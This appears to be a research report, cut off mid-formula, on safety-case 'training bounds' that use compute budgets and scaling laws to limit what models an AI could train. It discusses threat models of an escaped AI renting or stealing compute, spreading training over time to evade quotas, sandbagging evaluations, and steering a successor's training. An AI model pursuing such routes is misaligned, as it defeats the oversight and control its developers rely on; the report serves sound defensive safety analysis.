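# Using scaling laws to bound which models an AI could train within a compute budget

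## What the bound claims and why it is needed

A training bound is a claim that no model an AI system could train within a given budget, usually an amount of computation, would reach a given level of ability. Training bounds are part of the assessment of dangerous capabilities, which tests whether an AI system could, for instance, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. These tests measure what the system does itself. But AI agents can also write and run the code that trains other models, so a system that fails a test might train one that passes it. Ability tends to rise fairly regularly with the computation used in training, which gives some hope of setting an upper limit on the ability of models the system could train. In this report, the assessed AI is the system under test, and a trained model is any model it could produce by training or fine-tuning.

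### Inability arguments and their gap

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies (Feakins, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it. The first, called the inability argument, is the simplest. Developers were relying on it for most of their assurance at the time, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

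In Clymer and colleagues' version, an inability argument must hold in any realistic setting, even if someone put the AI on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. To support it, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways in which the AI or its users could cause harm, and designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that an AI would have to manage before it could manage the real thing. The developer then has to show that the AI fails these tasks even after extra training on them, and that such training reliably brings out what the AI can do. The developer must also show that the AI will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

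Goemans and colleagues worked this out for cyberattacks. One risk they consider is that an AI lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string hidden in a target system. The pass marks are based on how well people of different skill levels do on these exercises. Evaluators equip the AI with tools, try many prompts and train it on examples, partly to rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

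The steps above assess only one model, not the others the AI could build with the computing power on those unmonitored servers. The conclusion ought to cover those models too, because Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as AI-caused when it directly involves systems that "originate from" the deployed ones. The extra training in the third step doesn't cover them, because it only shows what the assessed AI becomes when the evaluators train it on their own data, which is one starting point among many.

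A developer could try to close the gap by showing that the AI is bad at training models. This is an example of what *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls an indirect inability argument, in which the developer shows that the AI lacks a skill the harmful act requires. The argument may work for a weak system, but it depends on the AI showing its full skill in the test, and it fails once AI systems become competent machine-learning engineers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, already refers to tests in which agents speed up the training of a small language model. A bound based on compute is attractive because it could still hold for an AI that is a very good engineer, provided the AI is short of chips.

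### Ability relative to a budget

The question of what an AI could train has a useful answer only if its resources are limited. Given enough chips, data and time, an AI that can run a training script could presumably repeat much of what its own developer did. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) made an early call for this kind of limit, in the form of upper and lower bounds on a system's capacities as a function of its computing resources. One use it suggested was judging whether a group of hackers had enough compute to retrain or otherwise compromise a powerful AI.

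METR treats ability as a curve, $s_A(x)$, which gives the score that agent $A$ reaches when it spends $x$, measured in money, time or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes results on "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded every model as unable to finish, even though some could with more tokens. A score from a capped run is therefore a lower bound on ability whenever the curve is still rising at the cap.

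Even if evaluators give a model a generous budget and its score levels off below the dangerous level, the AI might still reach that level by training a new model, which would have a different curve. METR gives some reason to think that new models can reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached on any budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) formalizes this idea. It counts a system as capable of a target if the work needed to reach the target fits within a stated budget. The accounting includes whatever a run stores, such as a trained model, because stored results can change later runs.

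METR's notation extends easily to cover it. Let $B$ be the whole budget in compute, $C$ the part that goes into training, $R$ the part left for running the result, and $T(C)$ the set of models that the assessed AI could train with $C$. Then what the AI can achieve, directly or through one model that it builds, is

$$K(B)=\max\Big\{\,s_A(B),\;\; \max_{C+R\,\le\, B}\;\max_{M\in T(C)} s_M(R)\Big\}.$$

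Ordinary capability tests estimate the first term, and a training bound limits the second. METR advises that expenditure should include all costs, including the cost of running experiments. This matters here because training rarely works the first time, and failed runs also use up the budget.

The formula doesn't cover the case where the assessed AI and a trained model work together. The AI might plan an attack and give the one step it can't do to a small specialised model, so that together they succeed at something neither could do alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews an inability case about stealth and lists a related weakness, that tools, memory and surrounding software might add ability the evaluated model lacked. It rates this weakness as high and still open. A trained model would be another such tool, so an assessor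 should set the ceiling low enough to allow for it.

### How models get their abilities

A model gains most of its general knowledge in pretraining, when a developer trains it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to produce a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

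Two well-known ways to benefit from pretraining that someone else has paid for are to start from an open-weight model and to use distillation. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), anyone can download, run and train further. Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. It can require very little training. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems.

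A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Loss is the error a model makes in predicting data held back from its training. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. They don't directly predict dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network, so inferring those from loss takes a further step.

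### The premises

In full, a training bound has three premises.

1. Within the period that the claim covers, the assessed AI can spend at most $C$ FLOP on training, including failed runs, experiments and the production of training data.
2. No training recipe available to the assessed AI turns $C$ FLOP into a model with ability above $X$. A recipe is the whole method of training: architecture, optimiser, data selection and schedule.
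3. The assessed AI has no access to weights or teachers that owe their ability to compute outside the budget, or else the assessor has counted what they contribute.

If all three hold, no trained model exceeds $X$. The definition of $X$ has to include a running budget, for the reason "The Last Ones" illustrates. For example, $X$ could be a level of ability when the trained model may spend 100 million tokens on a task.

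The first premise is about access to chips, and the kind of argument it supports depends on how $C$ is set. Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding "even absent any safeguards". If $C$ is small only because the developer monitors its cluster and enforces quotas, the safety case rests partly on control and depends on how well the monitoring works. If $C$ is an estimate of what an escaped AI could rent or steal, the argument is closer to pure inability, but $C$ will be larger and much less certain. A total in FLOP also ignores some obstacles. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives the example of a memory limit that rules out a large model whatever its FLOP count. Leaving such obstacles out can only overstate what the AI could train, so it makes the bound more cautious.

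The second premise is the source of most of the difficulty, because it covers every available recipe, while the evidence comes from recipes that people have tried. Much depends on what "available" means. On a narrow reading, it means the recipes that this AI has the skill to carry out. The assessor must then measure the AI's skill as a researcher, which brings back the worry about sandbagging. The argument also risks being circular, a fault on the checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), because the assessor may assume that the AI is too weak to find a better recipe in order to show that it is weak. On a wide reading, "available" covers any recipe that the best human developers know or may soon find. The assessor can then assume that the AI has expert skill and ask only what experts have achieved with $C$ FLOP. The wide reading seems clearly better for this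 purpose, and it is the one that makes scaling laws useful. The premise can still fail on this reading if the AI finds a recipe well beyond anything people have.

In the third premise, "outside" has to include the assessed AI itself. An AI that can copy its own weights starts with the benefit of all the compute its developer used to train it, and an AI that cannot reach its weights can still write training examples for a student. What the AI can train within a compute budget depends heavily on whether that budget has to cover the teacher's compute. An assessor has to treat the two cases separately. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that researchers who fit compute laws for distillation do so.

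### A plain example

Suppose a company runs an assessed AI on its own cluster, and the AI fails "The Last Ones" even with 100 million tokens. The company wants to claim that the AI also couldn't, within a month, train a model that would complete the exercise with the same number of tokens. The first premise is that at most $10^{22}$ FLOP (a figure invented for this example) could go to unapproved training in that time, as the company's quotas and usage records indicate. For the second, the company looks at models that developers have trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP or less, finds that none comes close to completing the exercise, and allows for better training recipes. For the third, it checks that the AI has no internet connection, no stored open-weight models and no way to read its own weights. It can't stop the AI from writing training data, so it counts the AI as a teacher and raises its estimate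 of $X$ accordingly.

The bound would fail if the AI found a single forgotten copy of an open-weight model on a shared disk. The first two premises would still be true of training from scratch, but the AI could use its whole $10^{22}$ FLOP to fine-tune a model that may have taken thousands of times as much compute to train.

### Whether anyone already makes this argument

Parts of the argument are in print, but neither the safety-case templates of Clymer and Goemans and their colleagues nor Anthropic's current safety policy sets it out in full. (OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks of their own, to which this finding does not extend.)

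The closest precedent for this bound is a remark by Clymer and colleagues. They suggest that developers could show that an AI will stay incapable throughout its deployment by extrapolating the relationship between training compute and capability to forecast its abilities. This is the right method, but they apply it to later versions of the assessed AI rather than to models that the AI could train, and they set no compute budget. The cyber template uses scaling trends more narrowly, as evidence against sudden jumps in ability within a model family, and it leaves threats from AI systems acting on their own to later research.

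Later work has broadened the claim more than the evidence for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers the sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". To support arguments of this type, it proposes inspecting the system's mechanisms, evaluating its alignment and red-teaming it, all of which examine the existing system. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing resources. It describes developers as moving from asking what a model can do towards asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Its analysis covers longer running time, better surrounding software and access to restricted data or equipment, but does not bound the new models that the actor might train.

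Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from July, addresses AI that builds AI through a threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Both tests concern what AI adds to a large laboratory with ample compute. An AI that falls far short of them could still be able to fine-tune a dangerous small model, and an AI that passes them could be unable to train anything dangerous with $10^{22}$ FLOP.

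The evidence for such thresholds is also of a different kind. METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and criticised its use of an internal staff survey, because calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the chance of substantial acceleration well before full automation.

Anthropic's policy also notes that AI systems widely used inside an AI company may have the opportunity to manipulate how the company trains their successors. A training bound could easily miss this, because the AI would need no budget of its own to steer a training run the company was already paying for. An assessor who sets $C$ by adding up unapproved jobs on the cluster would count none of that run's compute.

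## Converting a budget into training compute

The first premise of a training bound needs a figure in FLOP, but an assessor will usually start from a sum of money or a quota of chip time. Developers train most models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and one GPU-hour is the use of one such chip for an hour. Dividing the money by the rental price gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the work a chip does in an hour gives FLOP:

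$$C=\frac{D}{p}\times 3600\times F\times u.$$

Here $D$ is the budget in dollars, $p$ the price of a GPU-hour, $F$ the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and $u$ the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed a training run achieves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, uses the same formula in reverse to estimate the cost of a run of known size.

### How much an H100 does in an hour

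NVIDIA's H100 chip makes a convenient unit, because many researchers train on it and publish how fast their runs went. Its peak speed is $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The datasheets are easy to misread on this point. NVIDIA lists the chip at twice that speed, with an asterisk, and a footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the starred speeds assume sparsity (skipping weights fixed at zero) and halve without it. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity. At 40% utilisation, then, an H100 does

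$$9.89\times10^{14}\times0.4\times3600\approx1.4\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP per hour}.$$

Actual runs fall on both sides of this figure. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models that took 5,682 H100-hours and about $9.06\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or $1.6\times10^{18}$ FLOP per H100-hour (45% utilisation). *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports 19% to 21% for Turkish models trained on up to 400 H100s, and Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% in its cost estimates. Large runs are harder to keep efficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%, but warns that placing a job at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

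A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable central figure, but a cautious bound should use the best that a skilled engineer could get, which is at least the 56% in *Deep Ignorance*. That paper also cites an estimate that matrix multiplication on an H100 can reach at most about 80% of peak, so no BF16 run could do much more than twice the work in the formula above.

Training in lower precision can exceed this ceiling. The H100's listed speed in 8-bit arithmetic is double its BF16 speed, and newer chips also compute in 4-bit formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts the operations the model needs, whatever the format, and divides by the chip's BF16 peak. An assessor who adopts this convention can account for 8-bit training by allowing utilisation to be up to twice as high.

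An assessor can also estimate training compute without chip data by counting operations, a method that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes alongside the GPU-time method. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, plus the operations for attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another). For an 8-billion-parameter model reading passages of 8,192 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* calculates $5.8\times10^{10}$ FLOP per token, 22% of it from attention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out because it came to only about 2% in that model's pretraining. An assessor who compares a budget with published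 totals should check that they count the same operations.

### Prices and four budgets

An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Other measures are similar. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Individual offers vary far more, from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

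Newer chips are faster but don't currently make BF16 training cheaper. The B200, from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation, rented for $9.52 on the same November day, 3.2 times the H100's price. Its peak BF16 speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's, based on the figure that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses. Training in 4-bit formats could well make the B200 cheaper to train on than the H100.

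At $2.95 an hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about $4.8\times10^{17}$ FLOP. The high estimates below use 56% utilisation and, where the budget is in dollars, the lower price of $1.38 an hour.

| Budget | H100-hours at $2.95 | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to spend it in 30 days | High estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GPU-hours | 10 | $30 | $1.4\times10^{19}$ | 1, for 10 hours | $2.0\times10^{19}$ |
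| 3,000 GPU-hours | 3,000 | $8,850 | $4.3\times10^{21}$ | 4 | $6.0\times10^{21}$ |
| $1 million | 339,000 | $1 million | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 470 | $1.5\times10^{24}$ |
| $10 million | 3.4 million | $10 million | $4.8\times10^{24}$ | 4,700 | $1.5\times10^{25}$ |

The company in the earlier example allowed for $10^{22}$ FLOP, which takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, or ten H100s for a month, and costs about $21,000. An international agreement proposed by the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute, would require developers to declare training runs starting at this size and get approval for them. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines the proposal, which would also prohibit runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs about $2.1 million at the central rate.

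A buyer with enough money may still be unable to get the chips. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that when it looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. This makes the high estimates for the two budgets set in dollars look hard to reach, since they need a thousand or more chips for a month at the lowest price on the market. Relying on a shortage in a safety argument would be unwise, though, because shortages end.

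### What to charge to the budget

The final training run is only part of what a model costs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that these runs took less than half of that spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes small experiments that test a recipe before the developer commits to it. Crashes also raise the cost by lowering utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilisation of 21% for steady pretraining, but 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included.

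It is safer to assume that the AI can use all of $C$ for the final run than to subtract compute for experiments and failed runs, because an AI that copies a published recipe can skip most of the experiments that the recipe's inventors needed. This assumption also builds in a margin. Published compute figures for existing models usually cover only the final version, so comparing them with the AI's total budget treats its own experiments and failed runs as if they used no compute.

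Any compute the AI uses to generate training data counts toward the budget. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Generating 10 billion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore takes $2\times10^{21}$ FLOP, nearly half of the 3,000 GPU-hour budget. Every reinforcement learning run includes some of this compute, because the model being trained has to generate its own attempts before they can be rewarded.

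Running the assessed AI also costs money, since it must plan experiments, write code and read logs. On software and cyber tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, with millions needed for an hour's work and billions for a week's. SemiAnalysis was paying about $5 per million tokens for its agents in early 2026. At that price, a project that used two billion tokens would cost $10,000, which is more than the cost of the 3,000 GPU-hours but only 1% of a $1 million budget.

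Token charges shrink quickly. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell sharply during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 per year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. An assessor should therefore be wary of deducting much for tokens, and should deduct nothing if someone else pays for them. In the company example, the AI runs on chips that the company already provides for serving it, so its thinking doesn't reduce the $10^{22}$ FLOP.

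### How a budget can turn out too small

A dollar budget buys more compute when rental prices fall. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page lists an average H100 price of $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023 and $2.80 for November 2025, so the same money bought 2.4 times as many hours. But one-year contract prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Rental prices may be falling again, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026. A bound that has to hold for a year should use the lowest price plausible during that year. A bound stated in GPU-hours doesn't depend on price but has a similar weakness, because newer chips do more computation per hour.

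The AI might also get a larger budget than the assessor expected. An AI that can do paid work online could spend its earnings on chips, and a company could raise the quota of a project that seems to be going well without anyone revisiting the safety case. For an AI inside a company, the assessor can make the bound lapse when the quota changes. An escaped AI's budget is harder to bound because its income depends on abilities the assessor may not have measured.

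Time is the easiest of these to overlook. A training run can stop, save its weights and continue weeks later, so a monthly compute limit does not cap the total size of a run. Ten H100s provide $10^{22}$ FLOP in a month and about $1.2\times10^{23}$ in a year. Spending the $10 million budget in a month takes 4,700 chips, but spending it over a year takes fewer than 400, which the AI could arrange and hide much more easily. $C$ therefore covers the whole period of the claim, and the assessor should add up the compute from all jobs and accounts.

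### Trading training compute for inference compute

Using more compute for inference, which is running a model after training, can partly make up for using less in training. Ruiloba Portilla measured this tradeoff on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with around $10^{25}$ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with around $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ only by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The factor was about 10 on a test of reasoning over long documents. All three factors fit an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites.

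These factors are measured in tokens. A model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters, so it uses fewer FLOP per token, and the exchange is probably more favourable to the smaller model in FLOP than in tokens.

The effect on a training bound is large. Suppose an assessor finds that models trained with $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, the $1 million budget, fail a dangerous task when limited to a million tokens each. If the GPQA rate held for that task, giving each model 14 million tokens would make it perform like models from the $10 million budget. At $5 per million tokens, the longer attempt costs $70. Unlike the cost of training, the AI would have to pay this for every attempt, but that hardly matters for an attack that needs to succeed only once.

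Extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. The substitution also works less well for small models on hard problems. The post compares two open-weight models OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which was trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. This is mildly encouraging for training bounds, because dangerous tasks tend to be hard and long.

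It is much less clear where the levelling off happens, and for cyberattacks it may happen only at very large token budgets. AISI found that every model it tested on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, stopped improving within its usual budget. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, however, success rates kept rising. About 8% of the tasks were solved only by agents with 10 million tokens or more, and the newest models were still improving above 100 million. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that the maximum number of tokens a model can use productively has generally grown over time, so a plateau measured on last year's models is a poor guide to where the next ones will level off.

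A bound on training compute alone would therefore still allow a wide range of abilities in the trained model. The running budget in the definition of $X$ narrows that range enough only if it covers all attempts at the task combined, since many short attempts can succeed where one would fail. The models used as evidence must then have been tested with at least as many tokens as that budget allows. If they were tested with fewer and no one can rerun the tests, the assessor could compensate by raising $C$ tenfold for every tenfold shortfall in tokens. That rate is a little more cautious than the GPQA result, but nobody has measured the rate for long cyberattacks, and rerunning the tests is much better.

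## Reading attainable ability from training compute

Once the budget is in FLOP, the second premise of a training bound requires an estimate of how capable the best model trained with that much compute could be. An assessor can predict loss from compute and then ability from loss, or relate compute directly to the test scores of existing models. Scaling laws predict loss from compute well, but predicting ability from loss is much less reliable, which is the main reason to prefer the direct method.

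### From compute to loss

A training run takes about $C=6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, as given in the previous section. With a fixed $C$, the trainer can choose a larger model trained on fewer tokens or a smaller model trained on more.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They estimated that a trainer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion as compute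 increases. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each step adjusts the weights) for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

Chinchilla used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A bound based on Gopher alone would have been too low within months, so an assessor should assume that the AI divides its compute between model size and training data in the best way known.

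The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, often called the Chinchilla law, is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

The constants published in the original Chinchilla paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from one of that paper's charts and refitted the formula.

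| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, and the paper rounded the constants too heavily. As a result, the original constants imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the paper's other two methods gave about 20. The corrected constants also imply about 20.

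At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size for a budget follows directly:

$$C=6N\times 20N=120N^2,\qquad N=\sqrt{C/120}.$$

For $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly the 3,000 GPU-hour budget, this gives $N\approx5.8$ billion parameters and $D\approx115$ billion tokens. Minimising the corrected formula directly gives nearly the same answer, 5.7 billion parameters and 118 billion tokens. The table applies the same rule to the four budgets of the previous section, with losses calculated from the corrected constants.

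| Budget | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GPU-hours | $1.4\times10^{19}$ | 0.34 billion | 6.8 billion | 2.86 |
| 3,000 GPU-hours | $4.3\times10^{21}$ | 6.0 billion | 120 billion | 2.19 |
| $1 million | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 63 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.98 |
| $10 million | $4.8\times10^{24}$ | 200 billion | 4 trillion | 1.92 |

The loss is in natural-log units, so $e^{-L}$ is the probability the model typically gives the actual next token. This is about 1 in 9 at a loss of 2.19 and about 1 in 7 at 1.98. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the gap between the loss and $E$.

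Because the curve is so flat, small errors in loss correspond to large errors in compute. A 2% error in the predicted loss is equivalent to doubling or halving the budget at $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, and to changing it by a factor of nearly five at $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Errors of this size are common. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinchilla law on two large sets of training runs. The law's predictions were off by about 0.8% on average inside the range of the fitted data, but by up to 2% when extrapolated in model size or data alone, and by 2.5% and 5.2% when extrapolated in both. The law overestimated the loss for some lopsided combinations of size and data and underestimated it for others. The paper attributes this to the law's assumption that size and data affect loss independently. Its own formula instead raises the sum of the size and data penalties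 to a fitted power before adding $E$. This cut the 5.2% error to 0.7%, but the 2.5% error only to 2.3%.

Bias from badly tuned experiments is more dangerous for a bound, because it makes the attainable loss look higher than it is. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). They found no reliable law with 4 or 16 configurations per model size, and the law was accurate only with 256. An assessor who fits a law to a few small runs may therefore underestimate what a careful AI could achieve. Larger models are easier to tune. The share of random configurations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million, so an AI with a few thousand GPU-hours probably wouldn't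 waste much of its budget on poor settings.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget, and that many developers train smaller models on far more text so that they take less compute to run. With $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, the AI could likewise train a model of 2 billion parameters on 330 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives this model a loss of 2.22, compared with 2.20 at the best split. The best split would reach 2.22 with about 30% less training compute, but the smaller model can generate nearly three times as many tokens with the same compute. It could easily be more dangerous on a task that rewards long attempts.

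All these losses apply to models trained with a recipe and data similar to those Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022. Better recipes now reach the same loss with less compute, so the table needs a correction before anyone uses it as a limit.

### From loss to ability

An assessor can infer very little from a loss of 2.19 about whether a model can break into a network. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a body of text, and most of them have nothing to do with any particular dangerous skill. Researchers have tried to connect loss to scores on specific tests, with mixed results.

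Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the way multiple-choice tests are scored is one reason results are hard to predict from compute. They traced the score calculation for individual questions, using five model families and twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer among all possible continuations, which follows compute closely. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the correct answer was compared only with the wrong answers on offer, and fell further when each answer was marked simply right or wrong.

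Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from training compute because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which change with scale. Suppose a model gives 40% to the correct one of four options. If the other 60% is spread evenly, the model answers correctly, but if it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. A scaling law for the correct answer's probability doesn't distinguish these cases. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the shifts between wrong answers don't cancel out.

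This explanation applies only partly to dangerous tasks, which are rarely multiple-choice. But there is little reason to expect success on them to be more closely linked to loss than multiple-choice accuracy is, because an exploit, for example, either works or fails, and many different errors can make it fail.

Task performance often does not follow a simple curve in the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found such a curve for 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and then fell in one study but followed a simple curve in another, although both trained their models on the same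 text.

If larger models do worse on a task, the assessor can still get an upper bound by taking the best score at any compute up to $C$. A sudden rise is more serious, because the scores of weaker models don't predict it. This is a severe problem for a developer forecasting its next and largest model, but less so for a training bound with a modest budget, since developers have already trained many models with $10^{22}$ or $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a sudden rise happens below $C$, some existing model's scores probably show it, provided that someone has tested that model on the right task.

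*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that pretraining data determines how losses on different datasets and tasks relate to each other. Model size, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and even large differences in architecture had limited effect. An assessor who knew a model's training data could therefore predict its abilities from its loss fairly well. But the assessed AI would choose its own data. If it chose text about the dangerous skill, its model could be much better at that skill than its loss on ordinary text would suggest.

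### Capability boundaries

Because loss links compute to ability only loosely, we can look directly at how well existing models have scored for a given amount of compute. The most thorough study of this so far is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). For each amount of training compute, it estimates a capability boundary, which is the score that nearly all models built with that much compute fall at or below.

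Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing checkpoints (saved versions of models), mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and tested about 2,000 more with the same procedure. For each, they recorded the score $y$, between 0 and 1, and the compute $C$ the developer spent pretraining the base model. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so they share a value of $C$ and show how much scores vary with post-training.

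For each benchmark, the researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in the logarithm of compute:

$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{H}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}},\qquad z=\log_{10}C,\quad b\ge 0.$$

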